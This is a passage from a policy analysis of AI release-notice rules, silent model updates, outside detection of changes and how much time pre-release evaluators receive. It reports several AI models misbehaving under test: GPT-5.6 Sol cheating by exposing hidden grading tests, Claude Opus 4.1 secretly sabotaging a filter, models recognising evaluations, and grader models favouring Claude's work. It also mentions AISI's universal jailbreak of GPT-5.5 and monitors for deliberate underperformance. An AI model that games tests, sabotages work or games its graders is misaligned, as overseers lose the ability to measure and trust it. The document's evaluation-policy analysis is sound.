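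Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes all three states' laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He says Anthropic supported such laws because rules written before anyone understood the risks could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would provide evidence for more precise rules later. His description suggests that Illinois also relies more on disclosure than on advance notice, but he advocates these laws, and his summary is too general to show how the three states differ on updates.

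The argument for starting with transparency is reasonable, but if lawmakers don't get the evidence until launch day, they can learn from a bad release only after it has happened.

### China's filing rules

On paper, Chinese developers can file even later. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Under the filing procedure, which comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, providers have ten working days after starting a service to file and ten working days after a change to update the filing.

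In practice, Chinese regulators have been much stricter. They have expected providers of public chatbots to complete a review before launch, and Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public in August 2023 only after it had approval. Officials commonly test the service themselves, and a company that does not pass the review can't safely launch. This is the closest of these arrangements to an approval requirement.

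China's filing requirement is less useful as a template for safety review than it might seem. The assessment concentrates on what a chatbot says, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and much less on whether it can break into computers or evade control. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could use a dangerous model internally for months before the filing duty applied.

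### The White House accord

In September 2026, the American government tried to strengthen AI companies' own controls through a one-page accord. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open whether governments will write its measures into law.

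The US AI accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to access systems without authorization, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the monitoring covers both training and deployment, and that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

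The accord's continuous monitoring suits frequent updates in one respect, because it does not depend on anyone deciding that a change is large enough to report. But the accord has no notice period, so an auditor could confirm in June that a company's monitoring works and still not know about a model the company plans to release in July. An auditor's objection also goes to a committee of the developer's board, and the accord gives the auditor no power to hold the release.

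At a follow-up meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. None of these deadlines for setting up oversight depends on when a company releases a model.

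### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

By the end of November, Amodei wanted a federal law that went well beyond transparency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules to pace frontier model development in general. Companies would assess risks before both training and deployment, and outside audits could block an unsafe system (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). This would be an approval requirement for at least some releases.

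The proposal includes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to develop a more capable one. According to Gupta, Amodei compares the pause to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running too fast. He worries that a model speeds up research, which produces a better model sooner, which speeds up research again. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives some evidence that models speed up research. It reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

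A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the pause could do. Suppose a successor takes 180 days of work without the new model's help, and the new model makes work s times as fast. If the company has to wait w days before using it, the total time is

T = w + (180 − w)/s

If the new model doubles the speed of research, the successor takes 90 days with no wait, 120 days with a 60-day wait and 135 with a 90-day wait. If it makes research ten times as fast, the successor takes 18 days with no wait, 72 with a 60-day wait and 99 with a 90-day wait. The pause adds the most delay when AI speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei thinks it would be most needed. The calculation leaves out older models that the company could keep using during the wait. If they are nearly as good as the new one, the pause adds much less delay.

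The 60-to-90-day pause would not give users notice, because a company could sell the new model to the public on the first day, as long as it did not use the model to improve later ones. The rule would need to specify whether a rival could buy access and use the model to improve its own models. Even so, the proposal addresses internal use before launch. Embedded evaluators could spend the pause testing a finished model before the company used it to build a successor. The pause would help safety review far more if the law reserved the time for testing.

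Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026, in Axios) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. With the numbers above and a doubling of speed, a 14-day wait would delay the successor by a week. The company presumably decides which models advance the frontier, so a series of modest updates might never trigger the wait.

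Competition probably explains much of the gap between 14 days and 60. Anthropic also postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that alone waited 60 to 90 days with every model could lose its position, while a law would impose the same wait on its American rivals. Amodei says the postponement helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but this is the company's own count and doesn't show how many were serious.

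David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (Axios, republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). His objection is stronger against compulsory audits and embedded evaluators than against the pause. The pause would hardly affect a small company that adapts a model to sort invoices, because the company isn't using a new frontier model to build a better one. Axios also notes that safety advocates worry about small models, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule limited to frontier models would not cover these small models.

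### The rules applied to one release and one update

The table compares the arrangements by what an outsider would receive. "By release" includes the day of release itself.

| Arrangement | Who is told | When | Do updates count? | Does access follow? | If the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | US government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not addressed | Yes, for the government | No power to delay under the order |
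| EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | Within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of the provider knowing it will | Not normally | Only if the Commission demands it | The Commission can restrict or recall the model under other articles |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | AI Office | Report by release; revised report within five business days of confirmation | Yes, if they materially undermine the case for acceptable risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Same powers as under the Act |
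| California's SB 53 | The public | By release | "Substantially modified" versions | No | No power to block |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The public | By release | Largely as in California | No | No power to block |
| China's filing rules | Internet regulator | Ten working days after launch on paper; before launch in practice | Yes, if filed details change | Usually | The regulator can hold up the launch |
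| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor and board committee | No set time | Through continuous monitoring | Left to the company and its auditor | The company's board committee oversees repairs |
| Amodei's proposal | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Risk assessment before training and deployment; 60 to 90 days before use in building a successor | Depends on what counts as a new frontier model | Yes, for embedded evaluators | Audits could block deployment |

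Suppose the developer in the earlier 30-day schedule sells its model in California and the EU, has signed the EU code and takes part in the American framework. The model passes both the computing thresholds and the classified cyber benchmark. Before day 30, the Commission knows the model exists, and American officials may have been testing it since day 0. The AI Office and the Californian public may receive their reports on day 30, when the model is released. These rules don't require the developer to let outsiders retest the version it repaired in the last week.

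On day 60, the developer connects the same model to a tool for scanning other companies' networks, without changing the weights. Under the EU code, the developer must complete a new assessment before connecting the tool if the tool materially undermines the old assessment, but the AI Office may not see the result until several days after the tool is live. In California, the developer has to decide whether a model with a new tool is a "substantially modified version", and it publishes nothing if it decides the model isn't one. The American order does not instruct the developer to tell the officials who tested the model a month earlier.

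## How often deployed models change and how often anyone is told

Most of the rules let developers decide which changes to a released model are covered. That discretion matters more if models change often. Nobody has a complete count of the changes, but developers' changelogs show the ones they announce, and researchers have caught some unannounced changes by repeatedly sending a model the same question.

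### What developers announce

The Future Society's 143 updates come from the changelogs of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. That is an average of about 21 updates a year per developer over the 16-month sample. The true rate of model changes could be higher or lower, because some entries, such as the launch of an iPhone app, didn't change a model, and changelogs leave out any changes the developer chose not to announce.

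The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and linked each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice. The 61.1% share of potentially risky updates therefore reflects a judgement about what such updates could do and doesn't show that they did harm. The 4.8% share aimed mainly at safety and security may understate the safety work, since a developer can include a safety fix in a larger upgrade. The benchmark gains are measured from each model's first release, so a single update may account for only a small part of them.

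### The Silent Updates scorecard

To examine how well an outsider can follow these changes, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models for customers, often models made by other companies: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. They count a change as a silent update only if it materially affects what users see.

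The scorecard for the nine companies has 29 questions on version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. A yes-or-no question is worth one point, and a question with a numerical answer, such as the days of notice before retirement, up to three. The maximum is 37 points, or less for a company without a comparable chatbot. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not independently rescore the companies. Where every company scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

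The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere had a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the chatbot questions didn't apply to it.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or numbered names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
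| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper's tally and text differ) |
| Flags changes that bear on safety | 2 of 9 |
| Lists which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Discloses which exact version its chatbot runs | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

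The last row matters most for safety review. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which of them produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious, but it means that some scores don't describe the released version. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the API serves the version named in the card. Outside reviewers could spend a full 30 days on a model and still be unable to confirm that users received it.

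Contracts make it harder to check whether a model has changed. Six of the nine companies have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

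The hosts answered four questions, and six hosts met three of the four criteria. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights. A customer who uses the same open model at two hosts may therefore get different behaviour without knowing why.

A scorecard of published practices can't show how often companies update models silently. A zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence of a practice, which the company may still follow internally. A company that never altered its models after release but published little could score worse than one that changed them every week and documented each change. Meta's score also reflects a waiting list that limited access to its API during part of the study.

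The total score is also a poor measure of how well a company tells customers about behavioural changes. The six questions about retiring models are worth up to 12 points, while the questions about changelogs are worth up to five. A company could therefore gain more from a generous retirement policy than from telling customers about every change to the models they use.

### Detecting changes from outside

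In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study did not uncover a silent update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated their questions, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. A detector therefore needs a baseline from an unchanged model, or it will report ordinary variation as an update.

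*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated the problem as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers, but repeating such a comparison every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to each candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, recorded these values for the first token of the reply, and compared each day's averages with the next day's:

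S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two days, and n is the number of tokens. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only if S exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They estimate that hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 for the earlier method.

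One study followed 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one company) over more than four months, some for only part of that time, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Companies hosting other developers' models accounted for 36 of these, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Companies serving their own models accounted for one, or about 0.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's endpoints had none, but would have had about six at the average rate. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models fairly stable, at least through its API. The sample didn't include Anthropic's or Google's own services.

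When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

The method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. One of the changes, at the host Chutes, was probably a superficial fault in how the system turned tokens into text. The method also works only where the API returns probabilities. That was true of 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

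*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by looking for prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied. An unchanged model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to its weights can make it give only one of them. Daily checks of 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 a year for each endpoint. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that on January 29 the host had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The rate is only a rough guide because it comes from a small sample over a short period.

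### When a detected change matters

Safety reviewers need to know how the model's behaviour changed, and finding out requires longer tests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories and graded the chatbot's replies over 20 turns. The balance between helpful and harmful behaviour in gpt-5-chat-latest reversed between August and October 2025, although the API name stayed the same. The August results came from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the reversal. Customers could tell from the word "latest" in the name that the model might change.

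Some drift comes from outside the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured how chatbots' ratings of presidential actions changed in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the ratings from Gemini and three Claude configurations had shifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, less than the same-day gap between them and other models (0.67 to 0.88). Possible causes include updates, routing and web search. Web search brings new articles into the answers, and developers can't give advance notice of the changes those articles cause.

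A behavioural test can also miss a real change. Kaplan trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. If a rule required notice only when tests showed a shift in behaviour, a developer that tested only with reasoning on could honestly report no change. Customers who turned reasoning off to save money would still get the altered behaviour.

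### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Customers can protect themselves from a moving alias by version pinning, which means staying on a fixed, usually dated, version of a model. Pinning doesn't necessarily keep the filters, routing or hardware the same.

Some evidence suggests that models also drift under pinned names, but it is much weaker than the evidence on aliases. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate AI agents. An effect that averaged 1.18 on its scale over eight runs in May 2026 fell to exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that the procedure and model name were the same and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.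 Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in the same version between June and December 2025, but that doesn't rule out a later one.

In a small manual test, Chishti and colleagues found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their checks one day and failed a security check the next. They suspect a change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but one failed check could easily be chance. Researchers can allow for such changes by recording when they ran a test. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) treats a model's version and the date the provider served it as part of the system under study.

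Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version, and the retirement date depends on who runs the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10. Bedrock customers could therefore keep the same model 143 days longer.

A retirement notice gives the last day a model will be available. It does not cover changes to the model's filters or hardware before then, and it need not describe how the replacement behaves. Even with six months' notice, a customer could find tomorrow that the chatbot refuses different questions. The notice is useful for safety only if the replacement is already available and the customer can compare the two models before switching.

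### How many changes a notice rule would cover

If developers had to give notice of every update, a government office might receive about three filings every working day. At the rate in the Future Society's sample, five developers would file about 107 a year. The 813 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues found listed on OpenRouter would add about 700 more if they changed at the average rate measured in that study. This estimate is crude, since one change can affect several endpoints and the measured endpoints may not be typical. But Chauvin and colleagues' method ignored small shifts, and a rule that also covered every edit to a system prompt could produce far more filings. Most filings would probably not interest a safety reviewer.

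A duty to give notice only of newly named models would be easy to administer, but it would have covered none of the 37 changes, because each happened under an existing name. It also would not have covered the reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest.

If the duty applied only to developers, extending it to existing names would still leave out most of these changes, since hosts made 36 of the 37. That gap is serious for customers but may matter less for safety review, because storing a widely available open model less precisely is unlikely to give it new dangerous abilities. The remaining change was to Grok 4 on xAI's own service. A reviewer would want to know whether xAI had retrained the model or only moved it to different hardware, which can't be determined from the measurements.

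## How much time reviewers get and what short windows leave out

Reviewers who receive a model before its release often have only days or weeks to test it. Among the reviews from 2025 and 2026 compared below, those with a published length lasted between three working days and two weeks. Even the longest was about half the minimum of 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

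More time would have helped some of these reviewers a lot, but others had problems that extra days would not have solved, such as a model that cheated on its tests.

### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that the word "reckless" came from a current tester. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model's abilities are dangerous, but a policy on what to test doesn't show that testers have enough time to do it.

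OpenAI could argue more convincingly that the final days before launch are only part of its testing. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final automated sweep on the versions it planned to launch. When a company tests this way, a short final round doesn't necessarily mean it did little testing overall.

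This defence doesn't cover outside reviewers, who can start only when the developer gives them access. It also holds only if results from an intermediate version still apply to the final one.

### What the evaluators' records show

METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a version saved before training had finished, one week before the model's release, according to METR's summary of the evaluation.

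The most detailed record is of METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4. The next day it gained access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained and used the model. A newer checkpoint followed on November 7. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10, and a day later told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14.

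Most of the published results date from after the warning, so METR could use evidence from less than half of the two weeks for its main findings. Nobody seems to have behaved badly. Developers are still fixing a model in its last weeks, and each correction uses up a large share of a short review window.

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6, testing an early snapshot for three working days, according to Anthropic's system card. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, didn't reach a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 in the time it had because the model so often wrote that it was probably in a test.

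METR (2026) lists the kinds of access it received for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how many days it had. The access was generous and included the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards.

| Model | Reviewer | Time with the model | Kind of access | What limited the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | From a week before release | Earlier checkpoint | Did not have the final version |
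| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, with visible reasoning | A late bug; an incomplete comparison of test software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | AISI | Three working days | Early snapshot | Very little time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Apollo Research | Not specified | Pre-release access | The model recognised tests, and there was too little time to work around this |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | AISI | Not specified | Model and safeguards | Could not verify the final fix |
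| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not specified | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version and raw reasoning | The model cheated on tests |

The table has no row for the American government's testing centre, CAISI, because it has stopped publishing its results. Six reviews are also too few to establish a typical review length, and reviewers who had a very bad experience may not have been free to describe it.

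### The steps that take time

Reviewers need time to get the best performance out of a model, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with a better prompt, more attempts or better software around it, so reviewers who stop early will probably underestimate the danger. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes its results as a lower bound on the models' abilities for this reason. In 2024, after about ten days with OpenAI's o1, METR couldn't put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities, because small changes to the set-up had improved the results a lot and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

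When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it compared its own agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) with OpenAI's, but couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks. METR attributes this to its infrastructure, so more days might have helped only if engineers had used them to fix the software.

Testing a model on long tasks also takes time. METR gave the model 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, its largest budget so far. Performance improved only modestly beyond five million tokens, so a smaller budget would have produced similar results in this case. METR also ran two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final version had two attempts at each project and the early checkpoint had three, and all of them failed. These failures are useful evidence about ordinary performance, but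 two attempts can't rule out an occasional success.

Some tests compare the model with people. OpenAI asked 19 scientists with doctorates to find faults in laboratory procedures, and the median scientist scored 42%. Testers can collect such baselines months before a model exists and reuse them for later models. An uplift trial compares people working with the model to people working without it, so it can't start until the model is available. Anthropic ran its uplift trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot because they took longer than its automated tests. It then used the automated tests to argue that the two versions had similar dangerous abilities. This seems a sensible compromise, although it is weakest where late training changed something the automated tests don't measure.

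Experts also have to read what the model did. An automated monitor at METR flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff who read them confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also found seven tasks that seemed broken or unfair, and leaving these out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Without this reading, METR's estimate could easily have been off by an hour in either direction.

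Review takes more work as models take on longer jobs. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, an agent asked to book a flight may book the right one after doing something the customer would never have allowed.

The last step is to test again after a fix. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method that got past the safeguards for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify whether the released version worked.

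### What fits into 14, 30 and 90 days

The table below shows how time spent on one of these steps leaves less for the others. The working days for each step are invented, and the steps run one after another. The table also assumes that reviewers have access from the first day and can use every working day, which is more generous than the 30-day schedule in the opening section.

| Step | Working days needed | 14 days (10 working) | 30 days (22 working) | 90 days (64 working) |
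|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared automated tests | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long tasks | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation | 8 | Two days of it | Yes | Yes |
| Expert reading and grading | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fix and a retest | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| Uplift trial | 30 | No | No | Yes |

With 14 days, reviewers can get quick scores and catch an obvious fault, as AISI did within hours. But they will have hardly looked for the model's best performance, so low scores give little reassurance. With 30 days, they can finish the first four steps with one day left. If they find a serious fault, they can retest the repaired model only by giving up something else, such as the elicitation. All six steps take 59 working days, which leaves five working days for a decision in a 90-day window.

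A larger team could do several steps at once. It could also prepare more before the window opens, for instance by recruiting volunteers for the uplift trial as soon as it knows the date.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Some dangerous behaviour appears only occasionally. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

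P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. Someone who tests the model 300 times and sees no such failure has therefore learned little about whether the model has one.

| Runs | Failure in 1 of 100 runs | Failure in 1 of 1,000 runs | Failure in 1 of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
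| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 9,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 59% |

Even a failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations would happen about 1,000 times a day in a chatbot that handles a million conversations daily.

METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in each of three invented situations that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. It never took the harmful action. Ten harmless runs in one situation are good evidence that the model doesn't act harmfully there most of the time, but a model that did so in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance of producing ten harmless runs in a row. METR acknowledges that the sample of reasoning it examined was very small, and draws no confident conclusions from it.

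Two of Anthropic's tests show how larger samples help measure rare sabotage. In one, Anthropic asked models to write a filter for its own internal use, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the filter's purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 secretly sabotaged the work in 0.8% of cases, while Opus 4.6 never did. With only 30 runs, a reviewer would have had a 21% chance of catching Opus 4.1 even once. In the other test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a random sample of 9,000 requests that its staff had earlier made to its coding tool, and flagged no sabotage. If the checks were reliable, a sabotage rate above about one in 3,000 is unlikely for requests of this kind. The result is much weaker evidence about unusual requests, where sabotage may be more likely.

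The formula also overstates the chance of finding a failure when tests repeat the same prompts. Suppose a failure occurs every time with one prompt in 1,000 and never with the others. A reviewer who tries 300 prompts ten times each makes 3,000 runs but has only a 26% chance of finding it. In this case, the variety of prompts matters more than the total number of runs, and people need time to write varied prompts.

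Reviewers can shorten testing by running many tests at once, if the developer's request limits and their own budget allow it. For example, 3,000 eight-hour runs take ten days with 100 running at a time, but only eight hours if all of them run at once. Reading the results is harder to speed up. If a monitor flagged 7% of runs, as METR's did, staff would have about 210 to check. At 20 minutes each, that would take one person 70 hours, or nearly nine working days.

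### Limits that more days would not remove

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a review can fail even with good access. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case it put code in its intermediate answers to reveal the hidden tests that would grade them. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

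METR doesn't treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. Running the same tests for another month would probably have produced more cheating. METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, which it could write between releases, outside any notice period.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, for example that the company hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning. In both cases, METR depended on OpenAI for facts that it could not have found by running the model, even with more time.

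Apollo had difficulty with Opus 4.6 partly because it lacked the time to build less recognisable tests. But Anthropic, which had full access to the model, didn't solve the problem either. Its researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress the idea that it was being tested. The model then almost stopped mentioning this idea in a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, but measurements of its internal activity still often showed signs that it recognised the test.

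Confidentiality also limits reviewers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review was meant only to protect confidential details and didn't lead it to change its conclusions. METR still warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

Automation mostly shortens the running and sorting of tests. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing time when measuring an average score. It is less suited to finding rare failures unless reviewers set it carefully, because 300 clean runs in a row can look stable even though a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average had only a 26% chance of appearing.

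Automated graders also make mistakes. METR found earlier that one of its monitors caught 79% of artificial examples in which a model deliberately underperformed. With such a monitor, the chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure in 3,000 runs falls only from 95% to 91%. A shared bias would be more worrying, because extra runs would not correct it. Anthropic found that two of its smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave more lenient safety scores when they believed Claude had produced the work. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten.

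### The American review since June 2026

The American government's review of new models is harder to judge because its rules haven't been published. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. The White House still hadn't published it on September 10, according to a later CBS News report. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how many of the permitted 30 days officials normally use or whether updates count.

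The government intervened in two releases before it finished the framework. It first suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through the June 12 export controls. Fable 5 was already on sale, and its users and customers had no notice period, so businesses that had built on it had no time to prepare.

Two weeks later OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6. It had intended to launch the model openly on June 26, but at the government's request it released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". On July 8, 12 days into the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

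OpenAI used the delay for more testing. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, says that safeguard testing continued during the preview. When the models became generally available, OpenAI called the process its "most extensive evaluation period yet". That is the company's own description and gives no number of days, but it suggests that a limited release can serve as a review window, because trusted partners can report problems while most attackers still lack the model.

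The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Adam Conner wrote or co-wrote both its article and the October piece, so neither independently confirms the other. But his evidence on GPT-5.6 is strong, because it includes OpenAI's own statement that the government asked for the limited launch. His broader claim that the suspension of Anthropic's models frightened OpenAI into agreeing is plausible but harder to prove. OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

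### American testers first

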